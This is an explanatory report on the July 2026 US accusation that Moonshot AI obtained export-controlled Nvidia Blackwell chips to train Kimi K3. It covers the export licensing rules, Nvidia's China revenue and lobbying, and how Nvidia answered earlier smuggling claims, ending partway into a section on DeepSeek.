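# Jensen Huang, the White House and the claim that Kimi K3 was trained on banned Nvidia chips

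## The chips, the export rules and the companies involved

On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of acquiring advanced Nvidia chips that the United States bars from sale to Chinese companies, and said it had probably used them to train its AI models. Moonshot had introduced its largest model, Kimi K3, six days earlier. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had given an interview the day before Kratsios's post. In published accounts of the interview, Huang defended the use of Chinese open models and did not deny the claim about the chips. Press reports set his remarks beside the accusation, and many readers thought the two men were contradicting each other.

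### The companies and the government offices

Moonshot AI is a Beijing start-up that builds large language models under the name Kimi. It previewed Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the model's parameters on 27 July (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its answers. It is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download the weights and run it on their own machines. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI ranked K3 behind only two of the models it tested, Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic and GPT 5.6 Sol from OpenAI.

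Three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. The company was also seeking investment at the time, at a valuation of up to $50 billion, The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3* reported.

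Nvidia, based in California, designs most of the chips that the world's AI companies use to train their models. It sells many of them to server makers, which sell the servers to data centres and cloud companies. Several businesses may therefore stand between Nvidia and a chip's eventual users.

Kratsios directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president but does not write or enforce export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, does both. It decides which goods need a licence, grants or refuses licences, and keeps the Entity List, which names organisations that nobody may send controlled US goods to without a licence. A post by Kratsios is a statement by a senior official with access to government information, but it is not a BIS finding that someone broke the rules.

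His post also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, meaning training K3 on that model's outputs. Distillation raises questions of intellectual property and terms of service, which are separate from whether a company's chips were obtained legally.

### What training a large model takes

Engineers train a language model by feeding it text in small pieces called tokens, having it predict each next token, and adjusting its parameters slightly after every batch of predictions. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. According to InfoQ (2025), Moonshot trained K3's predecessor, Kimi K2, on 15.5 trillion tokens using a cluster of Nvidia H800 chips, eight to a server.

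The amount of arithmetic grows with the number of tokens multiplied by the number of parameters used on each one. K3 uses only a small part of its 2.8 trillion parameters on each token, because Moonshot divided most of the model into 896 blocks, known as experts, and only 16 of them process any given token. About 104 billion parameters are active at a time, according to the figures on Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card.

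A Korean model from the same summer gives a rough idea of the hardware this would require. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a plan to train a model with 33 billion active parameters on 512 Nvidia B200s, which are Blackwell chips, for about 70 days. K3 has roughly three times as many active parameters, so training it on the same amount of text at the same efficiency would take about 1,600 of these chips for 70 days. The true figure is probably higher, because this estimate leaves out trial runs, failed runs and the later training in which a model practises tasks and engineers reward good results.

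During training, the chips constantly exchange intermediate results, so a cluster with slow connections spends much of its time waiting for data. This is why Nvidia sells chips already wired together, and why the number of chips in one unit matters almost as much as the speed of each.

Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, is less demanding than training it because the parameters no longer change and separate groups of chips can each serve their own customers. K3 is still so large that Moonshot recommends running it on linked systems of 64 or more AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* described the recommendation as 64 H20s, but Moonshot's launch post doesn't specify which chip to use.

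Moonshot tested K3's programming ability on H200s, according to the launch post, and ran some other evaluations on H20s, according to the model card. Neither page identifies the chips used to train K3. The tests show that Moonshot could use some Nvidia hardware in mid-2026, which nobody disputes.

### Blackwell and the older chips

Blackwell is the generation of AI chips at the centre of the dispute. The G in GB300 stands for Grace, a general-purpose processor, and the B for Blackwell (Fortune, 2026). Buyers usually get GB300s as a complete rack, a liquid-cooled cabinet weighing well over a tonne, in which 72 Blackwell chips work almost as one machine. The B300 is a Blackwell chip that Nvidia also sells without Grace, typically in a server with eight B300s. Such a server fills part of an ordinary rack and weighs roughly a tenth as much as the GB300 cabinet, so it is easier to move, resell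 or hide. The rough estimate for K3 above equals about 22 of the large racks or about 200 of the small servers.

The H100, H200 and H20 belong to the previous generation. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. The H20 is a weakened version that Nvidia designed for China, to fall just below the limits BIS set in 2023.

BIS compares chips mainly by their total processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is 15,832. An H20 does 296 trillion, so its score is 2,368.

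| Product | Usual form | Processing performance per chip | Rule for a buyer in China, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | Rack of 72 Blackwell chips | Over 50,000 | Licence needed, refusal presumed |
| B300 | Server with 8 Blackwell chips | Over 50,000 | Licence needed, refusal presumed |
| H200 | Server with 8 chips | About 15,800 | Licence needed, case-by-case review |
| H100 | Server with 8 chips | About 15,800 | Licence needed, case-by-case review |
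| H20 | Server with 8 chips | About 2,400 | Licence needed, case-by-case review |

Other comparisons give smaller gaps. S&P Global (2025) cited an estimate that the H200 is twice as powerful as the H20, compared with more than six times by the BIS measure. The gap depends largely on the task. Training depends on arithmetic speed, and the H20 is very weak at this. Inference depends more on how quickly a chip can read its memory, and the H20 comes close to the H200 in this respect. A Chinese company with plenty of H20s can therefore run models for customers well enough and still be short of chips for training.

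### How the rules developed

US export controls usually work through licensing rather than flat bans. BIS requires a licence for certain goods, destinations and users, and announces in advance how it will treat applications. A "presumption of denial" means it expects to refuse, while "case-by-case review" means it may agree if the applicant meets its conditions. When news reports say Blackwell chips are banned in China, they mean that a seller needs a licence and should expect to be refused. The controls still apply after the goods leave the United States, so a trader who forwards a controlled server from Malaysia to China needs a licence just as an American exporter would.

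The current system dates from October 2022, when BIS first required licences to export certain advanced computing chips to China, according to the National Law Review's summary. Nvidia responded with versions that stayed within the limits, including the H800, on which Moonshot later trained K2. A year after the first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changed how BIS measured chips and extended the restrictions to the H800.

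The 2023 rule also covered Chinese companies abroad. From 17 November 2023, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company that was headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent was, wherever the company operated. Without this requirement, a Chinese firm could have opened a subsidiary in a country outside the controls and bought the restricted chips there.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere in the world. The rule also moved the existing headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips into the new worldwide requirement. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, which made it unclear whether the administration would still enforce the headquarters requirement. Lawyers at Hogan Lovells explain how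 this doubt arose in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*.

BIS clarified on 31 May 2026, in the memo *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that the headquarters requirement still applied because it predated the Diffusion Rule. In June, the bureau added in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the requirement also covered servers and other products containing the chips.

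It is less clear what happened in the intervening year. A bureau spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the memo only clarified requirements in place since 2023. According to the Reuters account in NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the best American chips might have been reaching Chinese subsidiaries in places like Malaysia for almost a year, in unknown numbers. Chris McGuire, a former US official quoted by Tom's Hardware, blamed the bureau's decision not to enforce some of its controls. His account is compatible with the spokesperson's, because a requirement can still exist while exporters have reason to think that nobody is enforcing it.

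Meanwhile the rules for older chips had loosened. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China in return for a 25% fee to the US government, as JD Supra recounted. BIS put the policy into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule moved chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if their processing performance was under 21,000 and their memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, but Blackwell chips such as the B300 exceed both limits.

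To export the chips to China, an applicant must show that American customers will not wait longer for their orders and that total shipments of the product to China will stay at or below half of what US customers have received. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export. The applicant must also name any users in China who will access the chips remotely, and the buyer must prevent military users from accessing them.

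The January rule eased review only for exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations anywhere else. A Moonshot subsidiary in Bangkok should therefore have expected a refusal, even for the same H200s that Moonshot could hope to receive under license in Beijing.

### Four cases in July 2026

**A Blackwell server shipped to China.** This is the clearest of the four cases. The seller needed a licence and would almost certainly not have received one, whether the server held eight B300s or was a full GB300 rack, and whether it came directly from the United States or through a dealer in a third country. China's own policies also blocked imports of Blackwell chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

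A company that already had an H20 in China generally needed no US licence to keep using it. Nvidia could also sell new H20s to China without a licence until April 2025, when the US government told it to apply for one. That July the government assured Nvidia that it would grant the licences, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the requirement remained. Tom's Hardware went too far in describing the H20 as a chip that neither country's trade laws blocked, because each export still needed a US licence and Beijing had objected to the chip on security grounds, as S&P Global reported. An H20 in a Chinese data centre is not suspicious in itself, because it may have arrived before April 2025 or under a licence afterwards.

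Selling a Blackwell server to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Thailand also needed a licence, and BIS's default was to refuse it. Hogan Lovells noted that the requirement carries strict liability in its current place in the regulations, so an exporter can break it without knowing that the customer has a Chinese parent. Under the 2023 version, BIS had to show that the exporter knew.

The difficult cases are servers that arrived between May 2025 and May 2026. BIS held that the requirement had applied throughout. But in the same memo, it told "bona fide" data centre operators that they could keep using and servicing their chips until further notice, provided they were otherwise following the rules. Hogan Lovells took this to cover data centres that may have received chips without a valid licence. The memo does not define "bona fide" or grant an amnesty to the original seller, so a Chinese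 subsidiary might have been allowed to keep running a server that its supplier should not have delivered.

**A Thai company owns a Blackwell server and rents it to a Chinese company over the network.** The Chinese company's engineers log in from Beijing, upload their data and software, train the model on the server and download the result. They get the same computing as if their company had bought the server, but export controls were developed around the movement of goods, and the server stays in Thailand with its Thai owner.

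The transaction consisted of the sale of the server to the Thai company and then its rental. The Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement formally covered the sale, but BIS had said it would not enforce the requirement for buyers without a Chinese parent. As the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) explained, cloud companies had worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that supplying computing power is not an export. In the ordinary commercial case, then, neither step required a licence that BIS was enforcing.

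In a well-known earlier example, the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison bought 32 racks of 72 Blackwell chips each, about 2,300 chips in all, and a Chinese AI company rented the capacity. Lawyers considered the arrangement entirely legal, according to Tom's Hardware. By the rough arithmetic above, that many chips would be more than enough to train a model of K3's size.

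BIS had set out an exception in May 2025, in its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A cloud company, its supplier or an American employee might need a licence if they knew that a model they were helping to train for a Chinese customer would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Deliberately avoiding that knowledge did not exempt them. BIS also warned that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for such work even if they had broken no rule.

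Each activity listed in the statement involves training models for companies with headquarters in China, but the sentence introducing the list limits it to military and weapons uses, so the statement does not require a licence for all such training. A chatbot company renting chips for a commercial model would fall outside the list unless the cloud provider knew of a military or weapons use.

Members of Congress wanted a broader rule. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control access to chips over a network much as it controls shipments. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, linked the bill's passage to what many saw as a gap in the bureau's powers. The bill was not yet law in July. On 6 November, Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia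 GPUs through European neoclouds*, wrote that US law still left cloud companies free to sell computing to Chinese customers. A US rule on remote access also dates from November.

The hardest question in July was when renting chips amounted to owning them. The headquarters requirement covers chips that are "for" a Chinese company, and BIS treats a change of user within a country as a transfer that may need a licence. Suppose a Thai company buys 30 racks because one Chinese customer has promised to rent them all for their whole working life and pays in advance. The Thai company owns the racks, but it is hard to say whether they are "for" the Thai company or its customer. In its 2025 statement and 2026 memo, BIS did not specify what length of lease or share of capacity would make such a deal a disguised sale.

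Kratsios alleged both kinds of conduct. The Next Web quoted him as saying that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand". If Moonshot bought the servers, whoever supplied them needed a licence. If it only rented time on a Thai company's machines, the arrangement may well have been lawful in July 2026, depending on the contract, who owned the hardware and what the parties knew about the model's use.

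## What Nvidia stands to gain and lose in China

When Kratsios made his accusation, Nvidia was selling almost no AI chips directly to China, which had supplied about a quarter of the company's revenue four years earlier. Nvidia wanted the market back and needed both the US and Chinese governments to allow the sales.

### China's share of revenue

Customers billed in China and Hong Kong accounted for $7.1 billion, or 26%, of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2022, the last before the controls, according to its annual report. The US government first restricted two Nvidia chips, the A100 and H100, in August 2022. Revenue from China dipped that year, then recovered strongly because Chinese companies bought versions that Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits. But China's share of revenue kept falling because sales to the rest of the world grew much faster.

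| Period | Revenue from China and Hong Kong | Share of total | How Nvidia counted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2022 | $7.1bn | 26% | Customer's billing address |
| Year to January 2023 | $5.8bn | 21% | Customer's billing address |
| Year to January 2024 | $10.3bn | 17% | Customer's billing address |
| Year to January 2025 | $17.1bn | 13% | Customer's billing address |
| Quarter to April 2025 | $9.7bn | 22% | Customer's headquarters |
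| Quarter to July 2025 | $4.0bn | 9% | Customer's headquarters |
| Quarter to April 2026 | $4.6bn | 6% | Customer's headquarters |
| Quarter to July 2026 | $7.9bn | 8% | Customer's headquarters |

Because the method changed, the top half of the table can't be compared directly with the bottom half. For the quarter to July 2025, Fortune (2025) gave $2.8 billion by billing address, and Nvidia later gave $4.0 billion by headquarters.

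Neither method shows where the chips went. Customers who asked to be invoiced in Singapore spent $10.1 billion that same quarter, for instance, but Nvidia told investors that the goods almost always went elsewhere. It added that US-based customers accounted for 99% of the controlled data centre chips billed there.

The last row of the table shows revenue from companies with Chinese headquarters, which had nearly doubled in a year to $7.9 billion in the quarter that ended four days after Kratsios's post. But in the same report, Nvidia said that shipments to China of data centre chips from the H100's generation made up less than 1% of its data centre revenue, or less than $0.9 billion. Nvidia could still sell gaming and workstation chips there, but the division that includes them had only $7.2 billion in revenue worldwide.

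Some of the money therefore probably came from networking equipment, or from Chinese-owned server makers and distributors buying for customers in other countries. Lenovo, for example, is headquartered in Hong Kong and builds Nvidia servers for buyers worldwide. Nvidia doesn't break the figure down, so this is an inference, but it is a good reason not to treat the $7.9 billion as a sign of diversion.

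### The H20 and the 15% deal

By early 2025 the weakened H20 was Nvidia's main AI product in China. The company reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales for the quarter to April 2025, made before the US government told it that month to apply for licences. It then had to hold back another $2.5 billion of orders.

Few customers outside China had any reason to buy a deliberately weakened chip, so Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for the H20s it had in stock and the parts and manufacturing it had already ordered. The charge equalled about a tenth of that quarter's $44.1 billion revenue and cut the gross margin from roughly 71% to 61%.

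The administration changed its mind in July 2025 and began granting licences in August. President Trump announced that, in return, Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. He said he had asked for 20% and Huang had bargained him down. The deal's legality was uncertain, partly because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Nvidia told investors in August that officials expected the 15% but that the government had published no regulation requiring it.

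Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, said in August that H20 sales could reach $5 billion in the following quarter if the politics improved, Fortune reported. They came to about $50 million, less than a thousandth of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter, according to VectorShift, a software company that publishes summaries of earnings calls. Nvidia explained in later reports that the United States had granted licences but the Chinese government had restricted the sales.

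### The H200 and Beijing's resistance

The H200, which Nvidia had not weakened for the Chinese market, was a much better product to offer. Licences began to arrive in February 2026, after the rules changed in January.

The government collects its 25% share of these sales as a tariff. Nvidia has its chips made mostly in Taiwan, but the licences require every H200 to be inspected in the United States before it goes to China, so each chip incurs a 25% import tariff when it enters the country. Using an import tariff also avoids the constitutional objection to the 15% deal, at least formally. Nvidia reported that it had been unable to pass any of this cost on to its customers and did not expect to.

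Sales were again poor. The licences covered small amounts for named customers, and by the end of July Nvidia had shipped only a fraction of what they allowed. It took a further charge of $0.4 billion for H200s it no longer expected to sell. Nvidia again blamed restrictions by the Chinese government, so a lack of demand from Chinese companies was not necessarily the obstacle.

Beijing discouraged purchases from Nvidia in several ways. It urged companies to buy from Chinese chipmakers and advised them against buying, importing or using Nvidia's data centre products, including those designed for China. A Chinese government agency also endorsed standards for the energy efficiency and memory bandwidth of chips in new and renovated data centres. Nvidia feared these standards could exclude its products even if Washington allowed their sale.

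In September 2025 China's antitrust regulator also issued a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the terms of its purchase of the networking company Mellanox. Nvidia had promised to treat Chinese customers fairly, and the regulator found that it had broken the terms by offering them degraded products. Nvidia had degraded the products to comply with American law, so following American rules could put it in breach of its obligations in China.

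### Huang's estimate and Nvidia's forecasts

Huang told investors in August 2025 that the Chinese market Nvidia could address with competitive products was worth about $50 billion a year, and that he would expect it to grow by around 50% a year. He gave little detail about how he reached that figure, and any company has an interest in a high estimate of the sales a government is preventing.

Nvidia assumed no data centre computing revenue from China in its outlooks for the quarters to April and October 2026. Its latest results, published on 17 November 2026, showed quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice the figure a year earlier. The company expected about $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027, still with nothing from Chinese data centres, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

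Zero is a cautious assumption and slightly too low, since some H200s did get through. But $50 billion is a fair measure of what Nvidia hoped to recover.

That sum has also become less important to the company. Spread over four quarters, $50 billion is $12.5 billion each, which would have added 22% to Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2025. It would add a little under 10% to the $130 billion forecast for the quarter to January 2027, or about 14% if the market has grown by half, as Huang expected. China would still be a very large customer, but Nvidia has more than doubled in size in a year without it.

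### Huang and the White House

Huang spent much of 2025 and 2026 in the company of Donald Trump, the one person who could change American policy quickly. Boak (2026), in *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump*, traced the friendship to a 2025 dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida. Huang was nearby to collect an award and said Trump had told him to drop by. He said Trump took to calling him "in the middle of the night" to talk about jobs, factories or national security. In 2026 Air Force One stopped in Alaska to pick him up on the way to a state visit to China.

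The effect of Huang's access to Trump is harder to judge. The H20 licence requirement came within days of the Mar-a-Lago dinner, but later decisions favoured Nvidia. Huang met Trump on 10 July 2025, and four days later Nvidia announced that it would get its H20 licences. They met again on 6 August, and the Commerce Department began issuing the licences that week.

The timing suggests that Huang influenced the decision but doesn't prove it. Washington was negotiating with Beijing over rare-earth magnets that summer, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 had been part of the deal. Several of Trump's advisers already believed that selling weaker chips to China was good policy. Huang may have persuaded the president, or the administration may have had its own reasons to allow the sales.

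His influence also did not extend to China. At the end of July 2026, after the state visit, Nvidia still said it was effectively shut out of China's data centre market.

Democrats thought the relationship was improper. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, complained that Huang had found time for a Mar-a-Lago dinner costing $1 million a head but would not testify to senators. Boak reported Huang's answer that everyone should want a president to succeed, whatever their party. In December 2025 Huang met the committee's Republicans privately at the Capitol, but he did not win them all over. John Kennedy of Louisiana told reporters that he would not look to Huang for objective advice on selling technology to China.

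### The bills Nvidia opposed

The GAIN AI Act, sponsored by Warren and the Republican Jim Banks, would have made chip companies offer their most powerful products to American buyers before exporting them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025. Nvidia objected that it had never deprived American customers to serve others and that the bill would restrict competition worldwide. Congress left the act out of the final defence bill that December, and Huang called the decision wise.

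Nvidia's victory was incomplete. A month later BIS wrote a similar protection for American customers into its H200 rule.

Other bills would have required chips to report their location, so that a regulator could check whether a server sold to a company in Malaysia was still there. These bills targeted smuggling more directly than the other proposals. Nvidia argued that mandatory tracking, or mechanisms that disable a chip in the wrong place, could create security vulnerabilities and reduce demand.

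Nvidia had some evidence that such features could reduce demand. After members of Congress proposed them in a 2025 bill, the Chinese government publicly questioned whether the H20 contained hidden vulnerabilities. Nvidia denied that its chips had any, but said the questions had discouraged customers, even though the bill never became law. Beijing also had other reasons to turn buyers away. In its report for the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia still described a tracking requirement as a possibility.

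The Remote Access Security Act, which the House had passed in January, threatened a different part of Nvidia's business. Nvidia warned investors that the bill could stop cloud companies from serving any customer with a Chinese parent company. The bill would let BIS decide how far any controls go, so Nvidia was describing the strictest way BIS could apply it.

In the same report, Nvidia warned that the government was considering restrictions on American companies' support for applications built on Chinese open models, and that these could have a material effect on its business. It named DeepSeek, Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi. Huang's argument that free models sell more chips was thus also a position Nvidia had put in writing for its shareholders, and it gave him a commercial reason to defend Kimi regardless of how Moonshot had trained it.

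### Should the world's AI run on American chips?

Huang's case for selling to China depends more on software than on revenue from any particular chip. Programmers use CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, to write AI software for its chips, and moving that software to another company's chips takes time and money. Each new CUDA user also gives others more reason to write tools for it.

If Chinese developers can't buy Nvidia's products, they will write software for Huawei's chips instead, and their work will improve Huawei's tools. Chinese companies can then sell the chips and the software together in Asia, Africa and the Middle East. By this reasoning, the controls protect an American lead in the short run but help to create a competitor that later ends it.

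Chinese open-weight models strengthen the argument. Users outside China run Kimi and Qwen on their own hardware, most of which is Nvidia's. If Moonshot and its rivals designed their models for Chinese chips first, users elsewhere would have a reason to buy those chips too. Nvidia acknowledged that its sales could suffer if open models ended up mainly on competitors' platforms.

Critics reply that computing power is what Chinese AI companies lack most. Moonshot, for example, had to turn away new subscribers after launching K3. More Nvidia chips would have let it serve more customers, run more experiments and train its next model sooner. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared the H200 decision in January 2026 to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The shortage is real, even though Anthropic competes with Moonshot and has its own interest in the matter.

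A related objection is that the chips could help China's military. The January rule requires Chinese buyers to keep military users away from their H200s, but American officials have few ways to check that they do. Even if every buyer complied, a civilian company could train a model on licensed chips and publish the weights, and the Chinese army could then download the model like anyone else. Nvidia has replied that China already makes enough chips for its military and would be foolish to depend on American ones. Huang told Boak that national security should come first, but that officials must be "very specific about the risk" before they restrict exports.

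Huang's case for selling to China is weaker if China would build its own chip industry anyway. The Chinese government was pursuing self-sufficiency in semiconductors years before the first AI chip controls, and it blocked the H20 and the H200 when Washington was willing to allow their sale. A government determined to avoid dependence on American chips won't become dependent just because they are on offer. Huang's best answer is that Beijing had seen Washington take products away for three years, and that Chinese companies might have stayed with Nvidia if the supply had been dependable, though there is no way to test this.

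Nvidia also told investors that its exclusion from China had helped competitors build larger developer and customer bases to challenge it worldwide. This is plausible, but the damage doesn't yet show in the company's results.

### Incentives to prevent diversion, and to overlook it

Nvidia's licensed sales to China were so small in July 2026 that losing them would barely have affected its finances. But it also risked losing the chance of larger sales later, which depended on officials in Washington believing that the company could keep controlled chips from reaching unauthorised users. A proven case of large-scale smuggling would probably make new licences harder to defend politically. The government had changed its licensing policy for Nvidia's chips repeatedly since 2022 and could do so again.

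The greater danger was to sales outside China. Smaller cloud companies, industrial firms and other business customers accounted for $40.3 billion of Nvidia's $89.0 billion in data centre revenue in the quarter to July. Tracking requirements, limits on renting chips to Chinese companies and stricter checks on buyers in South-East Asia would all affect this part of the business. Nvidia named the first two as risks in its own report. Companies list even unlikely risks in such documents, partly to protect themselves against lawsuits, so the mention shows that Nvidia had considered these measures, but not how likely it thought they were.

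On 17 November 2026 Nvidia announced a board committee to oversee national security and export compliance, which fits this reading. CBS News' *Nvidia's board forms export oversight panel after scrutiny over China chip sales* linked the committee to growing concern that the company had let restricted products reach China. *Nvidia adds board oversight of national security and export compliance* (Betz, 2026) also mentioned tighter US restrictions. The committee is weaker evidence than it looks, because the board created it five days after Huang resigned as chief executive and had other reasons to show that it was in control.

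However, Nvidia gets its money early. It sells to server makers, distributors and cloud companies, and attributes the revenue to them. If one of them resells a server to a smuggler six months later, Nvidia has already been paid and keeps the money. Nvidia says that it has no physical control of its products after a sale and must rely on its customers' and partners' own compliance programmes. That is true, but it also suits Nvidia, because a seller that looks less closely at its customers will find fewer reasons to turn them away.

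The money at stake in the Moonshot case was probably trivial to Nvidia. The earlier rough estimate for training K3 was about 22 large Blackwell racks. Analysts have usually priced such racks at $3 million to $4 million each, so the cluster would be worth less than $90 million, or under 0.1% of one quarter's revenue. No sensible executive would risk the company's standing in Washington for that. But diversion as a whole may be worth far more, and a salesman or distributor who makes his living from individual deals weighs them differently from the chief executive.

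Stricter checks would probably have cost Nvidia very little in 2026, because it couldn't make enough chips for the customers it had. Kress, by then interim chief executive, told investors in November that the cloud companies were using all their Nvidia capacity, according to the translation in *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网. The price of renting a B300 had risen by more than 60% since the chip's launch. With more buyers than chips, Nvidia could refuse a suspicious customer and sell to another, so it had less reason to ignore smugglers. But the higher prices also made stolen or smuggled chips more valuable, which gave smugglers a stronger motive.

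The balance could change if demand weakened. By October 2026, Nvidia had committed to buy $390 billion of future supplies, up from $279 billion in July, according to secwatch.observer. It would have to pay for much of this even if customers disappeared, so turning buyers away would then hurt the company.

Nvidia had also begun to share its customers' risks. In the quarter to July, it started promising certain AI cloud companies that it would rent their capacity, typically for six years, if they could not find better-paying tenants. These commitments totaled $36 billion. The total falls when other customers rent the capacity, and Nvidia may receive part of their rent. If any of those clouds can lawfully serve Chinese companies, Nvidia has a direct financial interest in keeping that business legal. Nvidia didn't identify the clouds or their tenants, so outsiders can't tell whether any Chinese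 customers are involved.

Nvidia's incentives also affect how much weight its public statements deserve. In its July-quarter report the company complained that reports of diversion could hurt its business and reputation "even when unsubstantiated and untrue". It therefore has a reason to dispute such reports whether or not they are accurate. But when the accusation comes from the White House, Nvidia also has to consider that it needs the administration's licences and its support against the bills in Congress. Huang therefore had a strong reason not to contradict Kratsios in public, even if he thought Kratsios was wrong.

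## How Nvidia answered smuggling allegations before July 2026

In the fifteen months before Kratsios's post, an AI company, several newspapers, US prosecutors, a senator and an unnamed official claimed that Nvidia's restricted chips were reaching China. Nvidia replied that it had received no evidence, that smuggling was impractical, or that it obeyed the law. News reports often called these replies denials, but Nvidia never said in them that a particular Chinese company didn't have the chips.

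### Anthropic's post and the "tall tales"

On 30 April 2025, two weeks before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect, Anthropic published advice to the government to keep the rule and tighten it. *Securing America's Compute Advantage* described smuggling as a major threat, with documented cases involving hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips, and said Chinese firms were rapidly setting up shell companies in third countries. It also included anecdotes about processors in prosthetic baby bumps and graphics chips packed with live lobsters.

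Nvidia's reply mostly addressed Anthropic's claims that chips had been smuggled in baby bumps and alongside lobsters. A spokesperson said American firms should innovate rather than "tell tall tales" about smuggling "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'*). Nvidia also accused Anthropic of trying to manipulate regulators to its own advantage. Anthropic answered that shell companies and smuggling were well documented.

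The National's *How lobsters and prosthetic baby bumps entered the AI chip export debate* (2025) traced Anthropic's anecdotes to a 2022 story on a technology news site, so Anthropic had not made them up. That site, Wccftech, wrote in *NVIDIA's Chips Have Been Smuggled to China Through Live Lobsters* that the unusual cases it had covered mostly involved consumer PC hardware. The anecdotes therefore provide little evidence about data centre chips, and Anthropic weakened its argument by using them.

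But Nvidia's reply was about large, heavy machines, while Anthropic had written about processors, which a person can carry. In the statement that Nolan quoted, Nvidia also did not address the serious claims, which involved shell companies and hundreds of millions of dollars. US prosecutors later brought cases that resembled those claims.

### Huang in Taipei

"There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," Huang told Bloomberg in Taipei on 17 May 2025, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says ‘There’s no evidence’* (2025). He said that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, so it is hard to move unnoticed and easy to track. He also said that Nvidia's customers knew the rules and monitored themselves, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Sees No Evidence of AI Chip Diversion Into China* (2025).

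His words mattered politically because the Trump administration had just decided to cancel the Diffusion Rule, which was partly meant to stop chips sold to other countries from ending up in China. If no chips were being diverted there, there was less reason to adopt a replacement.

Tom's Hardware understood Huang to mean Grace Blackwell systems, which were new and which few customers had yet. His claim is easier to defend if he meant only those. But he said "any AI chip diversion", and most of the Nvidia AI chips then in use were older models that fit in ordinary servers.

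Later that month Huang said that Washington could ban whatever sales it liked and "we'll comply with the law", as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Trying to Best Serve Chinese Market Despite US Export Controls* (2025) reported. He was talking about Nvidia's own sales to China, but Nvidia later gave the same answer to questions about smuggling.

The first detailed challenge to his statement came in July, when the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips had entered China illegally in three months. The report drew on sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals. The paper found the B200, a Blackwell chip, widely available on the Chinese black market, according to The Standard's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite US curbs*. In its reply, Nvidia did not dispute the $1 billion figure, but said that building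 data centres from smuggled products was technically and financially inefficient and pointed to its control over service and support.

A billion dollars was about 2% of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter to April 2025. Nvidia could have missed smuggling on that scale in its accounts, particularly since the sales would have appeared as ordinary sales to customers in permitted countries.

### The claims about DeepSeek

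Huang gave Bloomberg another interview on 20 November 2025, titled *Nvidia CEO Huang Says There's No Diversion of Chips Overseas* in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) later published. If the title was accurate, he had moved from saying there was no evidence of diversion to saying there was no diversion. On the same day, the Justice Department announced that it had arrested US citizens and Chinese nationals for exporting AI technology to China. *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025) reported four arrests. In December the department announced another case, involving $160 million in exports and attempted exports of H100 and H200 chips.

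Two days later, on 10 December, the technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips to develop its next model. DeepSeek is a Chinese start-up whose cheap and capable models had alarmed American investors early that year. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), The Information's unnamed sources said the chips had passed through data centres in countries where Nvidia was allowed to sell them. *Nvidia says no concrete evidence yet in alleged DeepSeek GPU smuggling case* (Chang, 2025) put the number of chips in the thousands. DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment.

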